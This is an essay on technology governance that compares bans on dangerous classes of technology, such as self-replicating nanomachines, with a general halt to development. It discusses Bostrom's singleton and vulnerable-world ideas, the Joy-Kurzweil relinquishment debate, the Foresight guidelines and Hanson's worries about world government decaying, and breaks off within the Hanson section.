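# Banning dangerous classes of technology versus halting technological development

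## The difference between a class ban and a general halt

A class ban prohibits one group of technologies, defined by what they can do, and permits other development. It might cover self-copying weapons, or superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) running without supervision. A general halt stops all or most technological development. Both policies respond to the worry that some future invention could devastate civilization, and both would need an authority with worldwide reach, since a country outside the rules could continue the forbidden work. Writers disagree about which policy such an authority should choose, and about whether a class ban would stay limited to one class for long.

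A class ban forbids one dangerous kind of technology, while a general halt forbids all new technology. Suppose engineers are close to building machines that gather raw material from their surroundings and copy themselves, and a hostile group could release them as a weapon that nobody can call back. A world authority could respond with a class ban on self-replicating weapons. Laboratories could still look for new antibiotics, chip makers could still shrink their transistors, and factories could still install new kinds of robots. If the authority imposed a general halt instead, hospitals could keep prescribing existing drugs and factories could keep making current car models, but nobody could develop a better drug or engine.

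A class ban covers both existing and new members of its class, while a general halt applies only to new technology. If self-replicating weapons already existed when a halt took effect, it would leave them in place, as it would nuclear weapons, unless the authority prohibited them separately.

### What a world authority is

An authority of this kind is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

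A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also counts cases with no ruler. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on each other well enough, the holdouts may find it in their own interest to join. If the code then coordinated behaviour across world society, it would be a singleton. World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one type of singleton, and even a government of the entire Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

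The definition of a singleton specifies how much power the agency has, but not how it uses that power. A singleton could contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Some singletons would behave like large bureaucracies, including by expanding their own powers, but Bostrom warns against assuming that all of them would. So we can't infer from the concept alone whether a world authority that began with one prohibition would stop there.

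### What each policy does to the stock of possible technology

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which makes the contrast between the two policies clearer. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain all "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A basic capability here is something people become able to do, such as flying or editing genes, rather than a particular device.

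The reasoning is that the direction of research affects the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually arrive. Funders can neglect a line of work for decades, but instruments and general understanding keep improving until someone reaches the neglected capability indirectly or the direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would never reach it. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continues.

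The conjecture is that if technological development does not effectively cease, each important basic capability that some possible technology could provide will be obtained by somebody.

- A general halt makes D false. The conjecture is not refuted, but it no longer predicts anything, because its condition has failed.
- A class ban on some capability b leaves D true, since everything else goes forward. The conjecture then predicts O(b), ban or no ban. If the ban holds for good, O(b) is false and so is the conjecture. Technology would be finished apart from one gap.

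If the conjecture is true in full, any class ban on an achievable capability is temporary, and only something close to a general halt could keep that capability out of the world forever. Anyone who thinks a class ban could be permanent therefore has to reject the conjecture, at least for that class. They could still accept a milder version, that *most* of the important capabilities will eventually arrive, because it allows for a few permanent exceptions.

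Anders Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that if some possible technologies could end the world, people have good reason to act together to keep the conjecture from coming true. He takes the conjecture to be about whether a civilization could achieve a capability if someone wanted it, and that someone may be an individual or a small group. It doesn't require every possible machine to be built, which would be impossible because the number of designs grows exponentially with the number of parts while matter and time are finite. This sets a demanding standard for a class ban, because a single exception anywhere would allow the banned capability to be achieved.

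His illustrations of the conjecture include Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew, which anticipated the helicopter by centuries, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which was conceived in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. These examples show that a long delay is poor evidence that a technology will never be built. They are weaker evidence about bans, because the helicopter was delayed by the difficulty of building it, and no authority was trying to stop it.

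Whether a prohibition leaves a gap in the list of capabilities eventually obtained depends on three details. The first is whether it bans having a capability or only using it. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, so an authority could let engineers learn how to make self-replicating weapons and forbid anyone to release them without contradicting the conjecture. The second is whether the authority binds itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2019 paper on destructive inventions, Bostrom considers a global institution that orders every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons but keeps its own arsenal as a buffer against cheats. The capability would still exist, however strict the ban was for everyone else. The third is how long the prohibition lasts. One that lapses after fifty years changes the order in which technologies arrive,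 which may be very valuable if defences come first, but it doesn't change the final list.

### General and limited relinquishment

Relinquishing a technology means deciding not to develop it. Bostrom distinguishes general relinquishment, which means giving up scientific and technological research as a whole, from limited curtailments of particular lines of work, and he reaches opposite conclusions about the two.

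He calls general relinquishment a "non-starter" for two reasons. First, it is unrealistic. He uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ways of organizing people as well as machines, so a complete stop would require almost all inventive activity everywhere to end. Second, if the world did manage it, the halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruins its potential. This kind of catastrophe is called permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops most of the technology it could have had.

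The judgment about how much a halt would sacrifice depends on the halt being permanent. A twenty-year halt would delay the benefits of research but would not, by itself, eliminate them. The judgment also counts unrealized potential as a loss, which some defenders of a halt would dispute. And a halt that applied only to machines and laboratories, and left people free to invent better institutions, would be less complete than the one Bostrom has in mind.

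The judgment about feasibility is better supported. Bostrom lists the requirements for a lasting halt in his earlier discussion of whether humanity might stop at some level of technology. Enough people would have to turn against further development to overcome the present momentum of research. The halt would have to apply everywhere, so that no country or underground movement could continue. It would also have to survive attempts to overturn it for tens of thousands of years or more. Bostrom adds that the means of achieving this, such as mind control or worldwide surveillance, might change human life so deeply that the result would no longer be a standstill.

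A world authority would make a worldwide ban on a class of technology enforceable, but it would also remove the usual correction for a mistaken halt. Bostrom, in a shorter chapter also called *The Future of Humanity*, observes that when one country in the past adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued in others, which eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A singleton, or single world authority, would have no outside competitor to do this.

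Limited curtailment is different from a general halt, and Bostrom gives laser isotope separation as an example. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with slightly different masses. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, a scarce isotope and the only one in the mixture that readily sustains the chain reaction a bomb requires. Established enrichment methods need large plants. Laser separation uses light tuned to affect one isotope and not the other, and could in principle enrich uranium in less space.

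Bostrom starts from the fact that an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. That difficulty is a large part of why so few actors have nuclear weapons. Any technique that yields weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller industrial footprint makes the weapons easier to build. Bostrom finds it hard to see how slightly cheaper nuclear power could compensate for that. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder.

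This example suits the case for a class ban because the benefit given up is small and can be obtained in other ways. A ban would be much harder to accept if the dangerous research were also the only route to a major medical advance. Bostrom also stops short of recommending a ban. He recommends that people discourage the research and decline to work on it, which requires no world authority but might only buy time.

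### Dual-use research

Enrichment produces fuel for power stations as well as material for bombs, so work on it is dual-use research, meaning that its results serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Biology has many other examples. A machine that makes DNA to order can help a laboratory study a disease, and could help someone else assemble the virus that causes it. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers should offer DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine. This proposal would restrict access to the tool but let the research continue, so it is neither a class ban nor a halt.

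Influenza research shows how hard it can be to control results once they exist. To understand the threat, some experiments alter flu viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous. Supporters of openness argue that publishing such work lets more people develop countermeasures. Bostrom notes that when scientists debated withholding certain findings on avian flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the findings than quiet publication would have.

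A general halt stops dual-use research along with everything else. Under a class ban, the authority has to decide case by case whether to allow it. If it forbids the research, it loses the benefits, and the ban starts to cover things that are not weapons. If it permits the research, people build up knowledge that may leave them only a small step from the banned technology.

### Broad wording, broad effects and later widening

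The complaint that a class ban is "too broad" can refer to a ban written broadly, a narrow ban with broad effects, or a narrow ban that somebody later widens. These are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A law aimed at one dangerous weapon can be worded, from the start, to cover a whole science. Bostrom imagines a history in which physicists of the 1930s discover that a nuclear bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The United States might respond by banning all research in nuclear physics outside secure government facilities, and universities would have to close their physics departments. Such broad wording may be deliberate. The government in this story cannot explain its reasons in any detail without spreading the dangerous idea, so a precise description of the forbidden device would come close to telling people how to build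 it.

A narrow ban can have broad effects that are hard to guess from its purpose. Sandberg's example is recreational drugs. After decades of prohibition, production and use remain widespread, but scientific research into the drugs fell drastically and has only lately begun to recover in the case of psychedelics. He attributes this to researchers mostly working in the open, for organizations that try to obey the law and depend on others for money and prestige, whereas criminal producers are already breaking the law. Secrecy orders on patents, which the US government has also used for laser isotope separation, appear to have had a similar effect, reducing follow-on invention and commercial use even after officials lifted them. In both cases legitimate work near the restricted technology shrank, but there is no sign in either of distant fields slowing down, which a slide into general stagnation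 would require.

Widening a ban later changes the rule itself, so finding such a change requires comparing the rule at two dates. The pressure to widen a ban usually comes from people working around its original boundary. The international protocol against blinding laser weapons, adopted in 1995 and in force since 1998, forbids weapons designed to cause blindness. Developers have since produced lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, and Sandberg thinks these may partly circumvent the protocol. States that wanted to close the gap would have to widen the banned class. Drug law faces the same pressure from chemists who design new substances to fall outside existing restrictions.

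A ban spreads when its effects grow beyond the class it names, in law or in practice. Broad effects and later widening are both forms of spread. Broad wording is not, because a broadly worded law reaches as far as its drafters intended from the first day. The distinction matters for the objection that class bans end in a general halt, because spread could in principle lead a world authority to stop technological development without ever having decided to.

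## The case for a world authority that bans only dangerous classes

Defenders of class bans think an authority can avoid this kind of spread by prohibiting a dangerous feature of a machine but not the science behind it. The idea took shape around 2000, in a dispute between two American technologists over machines that copy themselves. Both wanted people to give up some technology, but they disagreed about how much.

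### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

The dispute began with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in *Wired* magazine by Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) share a danger that bombs lack, because they could produce organisms or machines that multiply by copying themselves. He also expected that knowledge alone would be enough to build the new weapons. A small group, or even one person, might engineer a plague without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require.

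Joy considered two other responses and rejected them. People could colonize space, but most would stay behind and the danger might follow the colonists. Or they could build a shield that worked like an immune system for the biosphere, as the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested, but Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, which he described as restraining the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

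Joy's precedents were the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the later conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). Those are class bans, since microbiology and chemistry continued. But a limit on knowledge applies at an earlier stage than a limit on weapons, and Joy never specified which knowledge he meant. In some passages he wrote of giving up "certain" technologies within the three fields, and in others he questioned economic growth through science and technology in general. His article can therefore support either a class ban or something much closer to a halt.

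Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, read it the second way. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) distinguished three levels of relinquishment. Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted people to renounce all modern technology. Others would renounce whole fields, such as nanotechnology, and Kurzweil put Joy in this group. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers forgo particular designs but keep working in the field.

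Kurzweil thought that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a field, because it is where miniaturization leads and hundreds of unrelated projects are moving toward it. Kurzweil (2003) estimated in his congressional testimony, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, that devices shrink by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so that most technology would count as nanotechnology by the 2020s. Giving it up would then mean giving up nearly all technology, and only a totalitarian state could enforce that. He also expected a broad ban to drive the work underground, where terrorists would have the expertise to themselves. And he asked who would tell cancer patients that the research had stopped because somebody might one day misuse it.

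Kurzweil quotes, and accepts, Kaczynski's claim that the good and bad parts of technology depend on each other so closely that nobody can keep only the good ones. If that is right, it isn't obvious how his fine-grained relinquishment could work. I think the best answer on Kurzweil's behalf is that good and bad technologies share knowledge and tools, while his ban applies to finished designs. The same chemistry might build a medical device or a machine that copies itself in the wild, but the medical device does not need the features that make the other machine dangerous. This answer holds only as long as the forbidden features have no important use of their own.

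Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less than their articles suggest. Kurzweil wrote in 2000 that both of them thought technology should progress, and that they differed only over the "granularity" of relinquishment. Five years later, scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government had published its full genome on the web. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) agreed that publishing it was "extremely foolish". They regarded the genome as a weapon design that is easier to use than the design of an atomic bomb, because the builder needs no plutonium or enriched uranium.

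They proposed a narrow remedy, in which scientific organizations would reach international agreements limiting such publications. Researchers could still publish particular insights, such as that one mutation may partly explain why the virus was so virulent, and could perhaps share the full sequence with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They also wanted a large programme to develop defences against new viruses.

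Both had given some ground. Kurzweil accepted a restriction on information as well as on devices. Joy, who had dismissed shields in 2000, now called for defences. He had begun to shift earlier; *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes him as conceding in late 2003 that the "good guys" needed a head start. Their agreement doesn't settle the original dispute, because a genome is a definite text that an editor can withhold, while a ban on a line of research has no such obvious target.

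### What the Foresight guidelines forbid and permit

Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment was a set of guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build products of any size with molecular precision. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, drew them up after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and version 3.7 followed in 2000. The technology was hypothetical, and it still did not exist when *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) warned that it might not be feasible. The guidelines are therefore useful as a worked example of how to design a class ban, but they are not evidence of how such a ban performs once people have something to gain by breaking it.

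The central rule reads, "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It is the only development principle in the guidelines that uses "must not"; the others use "should" or "discouraged". The rule permits some self-copying. For example, a machine that copies itself in a sealed vessel, using a fuel not found in nature, would comply.

Kurzweil listed a second ban, on self-replicating machines that contain their own codes for replication. Under the milder 2000 guidelines, a machine could carry a complete description of itself, but its designers should "encrypt it such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". This was meant to keep the machines from evolving. When a bacterium miscopies a gene, the altered gene often still works, so natural selection can act on it. With the right kind of encryption, a single copying error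 would scramble the whole decoded plan, and the faulty copy could build nothing.

The lawyer Martine Rothblatt reduced the guidelines to a flowchart in a 2005 lecture. It amounts to four questions:

1. Does the technology copy itself? If not, developers may go ahead, provided it is safe for workers and the public and doesn't threaten national security.
2. If it does, does the copying take place in a controlled environment? If not, the ban applies.
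3. Can the operators audit the copying, by tracking where the machines have been and what they have done? If not, the ban applies here too.
4. Is the operator a responsible party? If so, the work may proceed.

Most of nanotechnology would leave the flowchart at the first question, so this is a class ban and not a halt to the field. The guidelines also included explicit permissions. Access to finished products "should be unrestricted unless this access poses a risk to global security", and measures against misuse were not to hold back peaceful applications or defensive work by responsible parties. However, the 2000 guidelines reserved the capability to develop molecular manufacturing, whenever possible, for actors who had agreed to follow the rules. This restriction covered much more than machines that replicate in the wild.

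Later versions tightened some restrictions and loosened others. In the 2004 version, the Foresight Institute asked developers to avoid any self-replicating system "except in approved and controlled circumstances", extending the restriction from machines that could replicate in nature to all machines that replicate. But the same revision relaxed the rule on tools. Only self-replicating manufacturing capability remained reserved for responsible actors, and anyone could have special-purpose factories unless they posed a specific risk. Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) allowed for replicating systems that could not act autonomously, with possible uses in medicine and environmental monitoring.

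This is some evidence that bans don't always widen, but it is weak because the drafters had no inspectors, no budget to defend and no violators to chase. A technical argument persuaded them that factories could do without self-replicating machines, so a stricter rule on replicators would sacrifice little, and they saw no need for stricter rules on other technology.

### The broadcast architecture

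A ban on free replication would sacrifice a great deal if nanotechnology depended on such replication. One molecular machine is far too small to make anything of useful size, so in early proposals small machines would copy themselves until there were enough of them to be productive. Each machine would carry a complete set of plans, as a living cell does.

Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture," as he and Freitas describe it, separates the constructor, which puts molecules in place, from the computer, which stores the design and decides what comes next. One central computer transmits instructions to an enormous number of constructors, one step at a time, for instance as pulses of pressure. Each constructor carries out a step when the signal arrives and keeps no record of the plan. The constructors can build more constructors if the computer transmits the steps for that. When the computer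 stops transmitting, the constructors stop, and a stolen or spilled constructor has no instructions to follow.

The design also has commercial advantages. A constructor without a computer is smaller and simpler, and a factory can switch to a new product by changing the broadcast. Freitas and Merkle's engineering argument concerns machines that nobody had built, but if they are right, manufacturers would have reasons to choose the safe design even if no law required it, and an authority would have fewer people to coerce.

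Kurzweil thought the broadcast architecture impossible in the biological world, while Freitas and Merkle point out that cells already use it, since the nucleus sends out messenger molecules that up to ten million ribosomes follow to assemble proteins. The two claims are compatible because the nucleus is copied along with the cell, so the organism still carries its own plans. In nanotechnology, an engineer can keep the central computer separate from the machines it instructs. That would make a class ban easier to design for nanotechnology than for engineered viruses, which Kurzweil in 2003 considered the more immediate danger.

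Engineers could also make the machine depend on a substance that nature doesn't supply, so that it couldn't keep running outside the factory. Jacobstein calls this a vitamin architecture. Or they could build a factory with no replicators at all. Its nanoscale parts would be fixed in place and work like assembly robots, passing small pieces up to larger machines, and any part that someone removed would be inert. Chris Phoenix and Drexler worked out this alternative in 2004. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, they concluded that society can and should prohibit dangerous self-replicating nanomachines, because manufacturing would lose nothing.

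None of this makes the dangerous machine impossible. Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that carries the machinery to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so. A lawful constructor has some or all of the machinery but not the instructions, which an outlaw would need to add. Jacobstein thought a sophisticated terrorist group could do this, though with considerable difficulty. Someone would therefore still have to stop such a group.

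### Whether world reach lets a ban be narrower

The Foresight drafters were wary of banning the technology by treaty. They wrote that a completely effective ban could in theory remove the danger, but one that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded the ban. They also feared that strict treaties would put law-abiding countries at a disadvantage. Someone who favours a world authority can accept both points and still support a ban, because under that authority no country could gain an advantage by staying outside the rules.

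The clearest picture of such an authority is Bostrom's singleton that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes unnoticed. In the same paper, he suggests that it might even increase the diversity of its population if that served its goals, and that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies in different regions, so that if one stagnated, the others could overtake it or set an example. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would expand its own powers, but this doesn't establish how likely a restrained one would be.

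A more specific argument is that an authority without rivals could ban less than a state in an arms race. A state in a race has reasons to restrict work that isn't dangerous in itself. Rivals can learn from research that is only related to weapons, so the state keeps it secret, as the US government did with some patents on laser isotope separation. It may also withhold tools and materials to slow a rival down. And since it can't inspect factories abroad, it has to control its exports, including equipment with many harmless uses. A world authority would have no competitor to keep secrets from or slow down, and its inspectors could visit the factories, so it could leave the equipment on the market and check for the forbidden use.

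Freitas and Merkle quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argued that because Britain prohibited private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, German missiles fell on London instead of British ones on Germany. Reynolds was arguing against bans in general, but his example depends on a rival power beyond the reach of the law, which a world authority would not face. The example is also weak as history, because nearly seventy years separate the act from the V-2 attacks, and the missiles came from a state programme, whereas the act restricted private experimenters.

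The argument from world reach has two gaps. One is that an authority without foreign rivals may still worry about domestic ones. To count as a singleton, it must prevent internal threats to its supremacy, and Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. The authority might then treat research that helped people hide from inspectors or resist them as suspect, even if it had nothing to do with replicators. Bostrom notes that wider use of cryptography may make some kinds of singleton harder to form, and an authority of one of those kinds would have an obvious motive to restrict cryptography.

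The other gap is detection. Joy observed that a ban is harder to verify when the banned activity is hard to distinguish from legitimate work. He thought nuclear technology had been relatively easy to verify, because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and instruments could detect radioactivity. A world authority's inspectors could enter every laboratory, but that access wouldn't help them recognize what they found there. If a lawful experiment looks like a forbidden one, the authority will be tempted to prohibit both.

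A worldwide authority weakens the competitive pressures towards a broad ban, but does little about the pressures that come from poor detection. It should help most where the banned thing is easy to recognize, such as a constructor that carries its own plans, and least where it is a file on somebody's computer. Even an authority that banned very little could have to inspect nearly everything. Joy argued that verifying relinquishment in commercial industries would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, both online and in physical plants, and that this would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

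### Rules meant to keep a ban narrow

The founders of a world authority could write limits on its power into the law that creates it, rather than rely on the authority to restrain itself. The most obvious limit is a narrow jurisdiction. The Foresight drafters wanted regulators to have "specific and clear mandates" and recommended the "minimum necessary legal environment" for safe development.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas studied how fast replicators that feed on living things could consume the biosphere. He recommended an immediate international moratorium limited to experiments with "autonomous foraging replicators" made of nonbiological hardware. He exempted purely biological work, which other guidelines already covered, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. Four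 years later, Freitas and Merkle defended this as a "carefully targeted moratorium" that would leave safe kinds of manufacturing legal, with monitoring in proportion to the risk.

Supporters of a selective ban argue that societies already regulate this way. Anyone may buy a highway flare, but only licensed professionals may set off skyrockets, only military specialists may use high-yield plastic explosives, and treaties confine nuclear explosives to a handful of countries. Restricting nuclear explosives has not led to a ban on flares. The comparison is encouraging, but a lawful nanofactory might contain most of what someone needs to build a replicator, while a flare is little help in building a nuclear bomb.

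Rothblatt objected that the drafters wanted rules to be both specific and minimal, and that these goals conflict because, in a lawyer's experience, regulations get longer as they get more specific. The objection is fair about length, but a long rulebook can still prohibit very little, because exemptions take up space too. Freitas's moratorium would be shorter without its exclusions, but it would forbid much more.

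A second safeguard is to put the burden of proof on the authority, so that a technology stays legal until the authority shows that it belongs to the banned class. The Foresight guidelines take this approach to products, which are free unless they pose a risk. For replicators, the 2004 version reverses the presumption and requires developers to get approval first. This division seems sensible, because people might be able to repair the harm from wrongly permitting a new kind of factory but might not get the chance with a wild replicator. However, much then depends on whether a borderline case is initially treated as a product or a replicator.

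With an expiry date, a restriction would lapse by default unless the authority chose to renew it. The 2000 Foresight guidelines contain no such provision. Their "termination dates" are a safety feature of devices, which would stop working after a set time. The closest precedent is the US guidelines on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources, which biologists adopted in the 1970s and regulators gradually relaxed. The physicist Freeman Dyson had that case in mind when he called the Foresight guidelines "a bit too cautious", as Freitas and Merkle report, and added that people could always relax them as they gained experience.

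Expiry dates suit the restrictions around a central ban, such as controls on related research, better than the ban itself. Scientists gained experience with recombinant DNA because the guidelines allowed experiments to continue under supervision. A complete ban would provide no such experience, so the arguments for renewing it would be much the same as those for adopting it. A deadlocked assembly could also let a ban on self-replicating weapons lapse by accident.

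A right of appeal would protect researchers whose work falls near the boundary. Several of Rothblatt's four questions would suit a tribunal, since outsiders can check whether a machine copies itself and whether its surroundings are sealed. Whether an operator is responsible is more a matter of opinion, and Jacobstein admits that countries would struggle to agree on a definition. A singleton, such as a democratic world republic, could write an appeal court into its constitution, but no outside power could make it obey the court's rulings. Expiry dates and limited mandates would likewise hold only as long as the authority's own institutions upheld them.

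### Binding people who never agreed

Any argument from the Foresight guidelines must address the fact that they were voluntary. A terrorist group would ignore them, and even respectable organizations were slow to sign up. The first corporate supporter, Zyvex, employed both Freitas and Merkle, who had helped write the guidelines. Jacobstein concedes that frank talk about long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". Later versions asked developers to score themselves from zero to five, but Rothblatt complained that the score had no consequences.

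The drafters answered that voluntary rules had worked before. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their recombinant DNA experiments for review even though they had no obligation to. This is good evidence about laboratories with reputations to protect, but little evidence about the people a ban on self-replicating weapons is meant to stop.

The drafters hoped their voluntary guidelines would become specific enough to support enforceable law, with laboratory certification, random inspections, compulsory insurance and stiff penalties. An early attempt to interest legislators had little effect. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a review of possible safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, but the final law kept only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

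Legal force would not be enough to enforce the ban. Jacobstein notes that massive violations of the Biological Weapons Convention began almost as soon as states signed it, and that nuclear controls did better partly because the raw materials were scarce. Mature nanotechnology would use carbon, which is everywhere. A world authority could compel every government to enforce the ban, but it would still have to find the individuals who broke it.

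To give governments a reason to cooperate, Rothblatt proposed a treaty body called IntelRep that would hold exclusive worldwide rights to self-replicating technology. Its member states would prosecute anyone who infringed those rights. Rothblatt supposed the rights were worth $100 billion and suggested selling shares in them to fund three competing laboratories. The worst risks would then be concentrated in a few highly visible places, much as the 1946 plan for atomic energy would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. But IntelRep would permit some replication in open environments, which the Foresight guidelines forbid. It would also have a financial reason to interpret "self-replicating" as broadly as it could, because it would profit from its monopoly on such machines.

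Freitas and Merkle put more weight on monitoring and on defences prepared in advance. Freitas had calculated that the supply of energy and chemical elements, and the heat the machines would give off, would limit how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. How far an outbreak spread would depend above all on how ready people were to stop it. This gives an authority a reason to keep its ban narrow, since researchers can't prepare defences against machines they are forbidden to study even in simulation.

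A narrow ban may also be easier to enforce. The Foresight guidelines warn that people would ignore rules they considered too restrictive, and that overly strict rules would drive research underground. Most nanotechnologists would lose nothing by complying with a ban on only those replicators that can survive in the wild, and they would have good reason to report a colleague who didn't comply. If the authority banned all nanotechnology, it would have to watch these people too.

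## The case that narrow bans end in general stagnation

Critics of class bans doubt that careful drafting can keep a ban narrow for long. They expect it to grow until a world authority has stopped most technological development, whether or not anyone meant it to. This could happen in four ways:

- Other technologies may need the banned one. A ban on enriching uranium, for example, would leave most nuclear power stations without fuel.
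- Enforcement may extend to ingredients and neighbouring research. Governments that want to prevent home-made bombs already restrict some fertilisers.
- The banned thing may get cheaper, so that the authority has to watch more people. A virus that only ten laboratories can build today might later be within reach of ten thousand hobbyists.
- The enforcing institution may widen its own remit. Inspectors hired to look for self-replicating weapons might start licensing ordinary factory robots.

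A ban could spread a little in any of these ways without doing much harm. To cause general stagnation, it would have to keep spreading until it covered most of what people invent, so the critics also need to explain why it wouldn't stop sooner.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's imagined history, "easy nukes", is the clearest illustration of enforcement that keeps spreading. It begins with a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, anyone can start that reaction and make a nuclear bomb by using a battery to send a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

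Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the idea. He and Albert Einstein convince President Roosevelt, who imposes the ban on nuclear physics. Suppose the Supreme Court lets it stand. The staff and students forced out of their departments wonder what the danger is. Some work it out, and a few of those tell colleagues in order to impress them, or publish the secret because they oppose the ban. Even if nobody in the United States talks, scientists abroad will eventually make the same discovery.

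The government could go after the materials instead. It can't realistically eliminate metal, so it bans glass production and confiscates windowpanes, batteries and magnets. But bits of glass are still scattered everywhere, and some people have hidden their batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities, and the inhabitants flee others. Society gives up electricity and glass. The police use paid informers, frequent raids and constant monitoring to find forbidden materials, and may execute on the spot anyone who has them.

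In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them any more. Even then, the danger would return once people relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

A ban on one device therefore ends with a civilization that has no electricity. This happens because the device's ingredients are all in everyday use, so the authority can't control them without disrupting everyday life. With real nuclear weapons, inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium and leave common materials such as glass unrestricted. Bostrom says that restricting access to materials is a great way to reduce some threats, but that it fails when too much of the economy needs the ingredients, or when they were already everywhere before anyone had the dangerous idea.

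The authority also can't settle for partial enforcement. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If the authority stopped 99% of them, the remaining eighty could still destroy eighty cities. Strict enforcement would matter less if making one small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, since most cities would probably survive. But that much difficulty would not be enough protection if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release.

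The story is weaker evidence that bans cause stagnation than it seems. The bombs cause much of the ruin, and a government that didn't restrict glass would lose its cities too. The government also restricts materials only because it can't watch people closely enough. Bostrom's alternative is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. If it worked, people could keep using glass and perhaps keep their physics departments open. They would lose their privacy, which may well be worse than losing some technology, but that is an objection to tyranny more than to stagnation.

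### Hanson on decay and imitation

The economist Robin Hanson is more concerned with what happens to global institutions over time. In *Will World Government Rot?* he contrasts systems that keep innovating, such as biospheres and industries with many competing firms, with systems that tend to decay, such as individual organisms, software, bodies of law and empires.

Software is his clearest example. Programmers add features and adapt to new hardware haphazardly, so parts that were separate come to depend on each other. Each further change then gets harder, until the owners replace the system with one written from scratch. Legal systems also grow more tangled, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. A world authority's rulebook could grow the same way, starting with one ban and accumulating definitions, exemptions and licensing schemes until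 officials found it much easier to add a rule than to remove one. No outside power could replace the whole rulebook.

Hanson adds that, as the threat of outside competition weakens, people in government are freer to fight over spoils, suppress dissent and entrench themselves. But he presents rot as a risk, not a forecast. He ends by asking why some systems renew themselves and others decay, and whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough. If so, that is a reason to prefer a class ban to wider forms of world government, because an agency with one prohibition and few connections to other law has fewer parts that can become tangled.

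Hanson's other argument suggests that stagnation could spread around the world without a world authority. *The World Forager Elite*, which he wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, responds to the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who blamed changing American attitudes and regulation for the decline of nuclear power and private planes. Hanson wondered why regulation in one country would kill a technology when dozens of other countries could have adopted it and gained an advantage.

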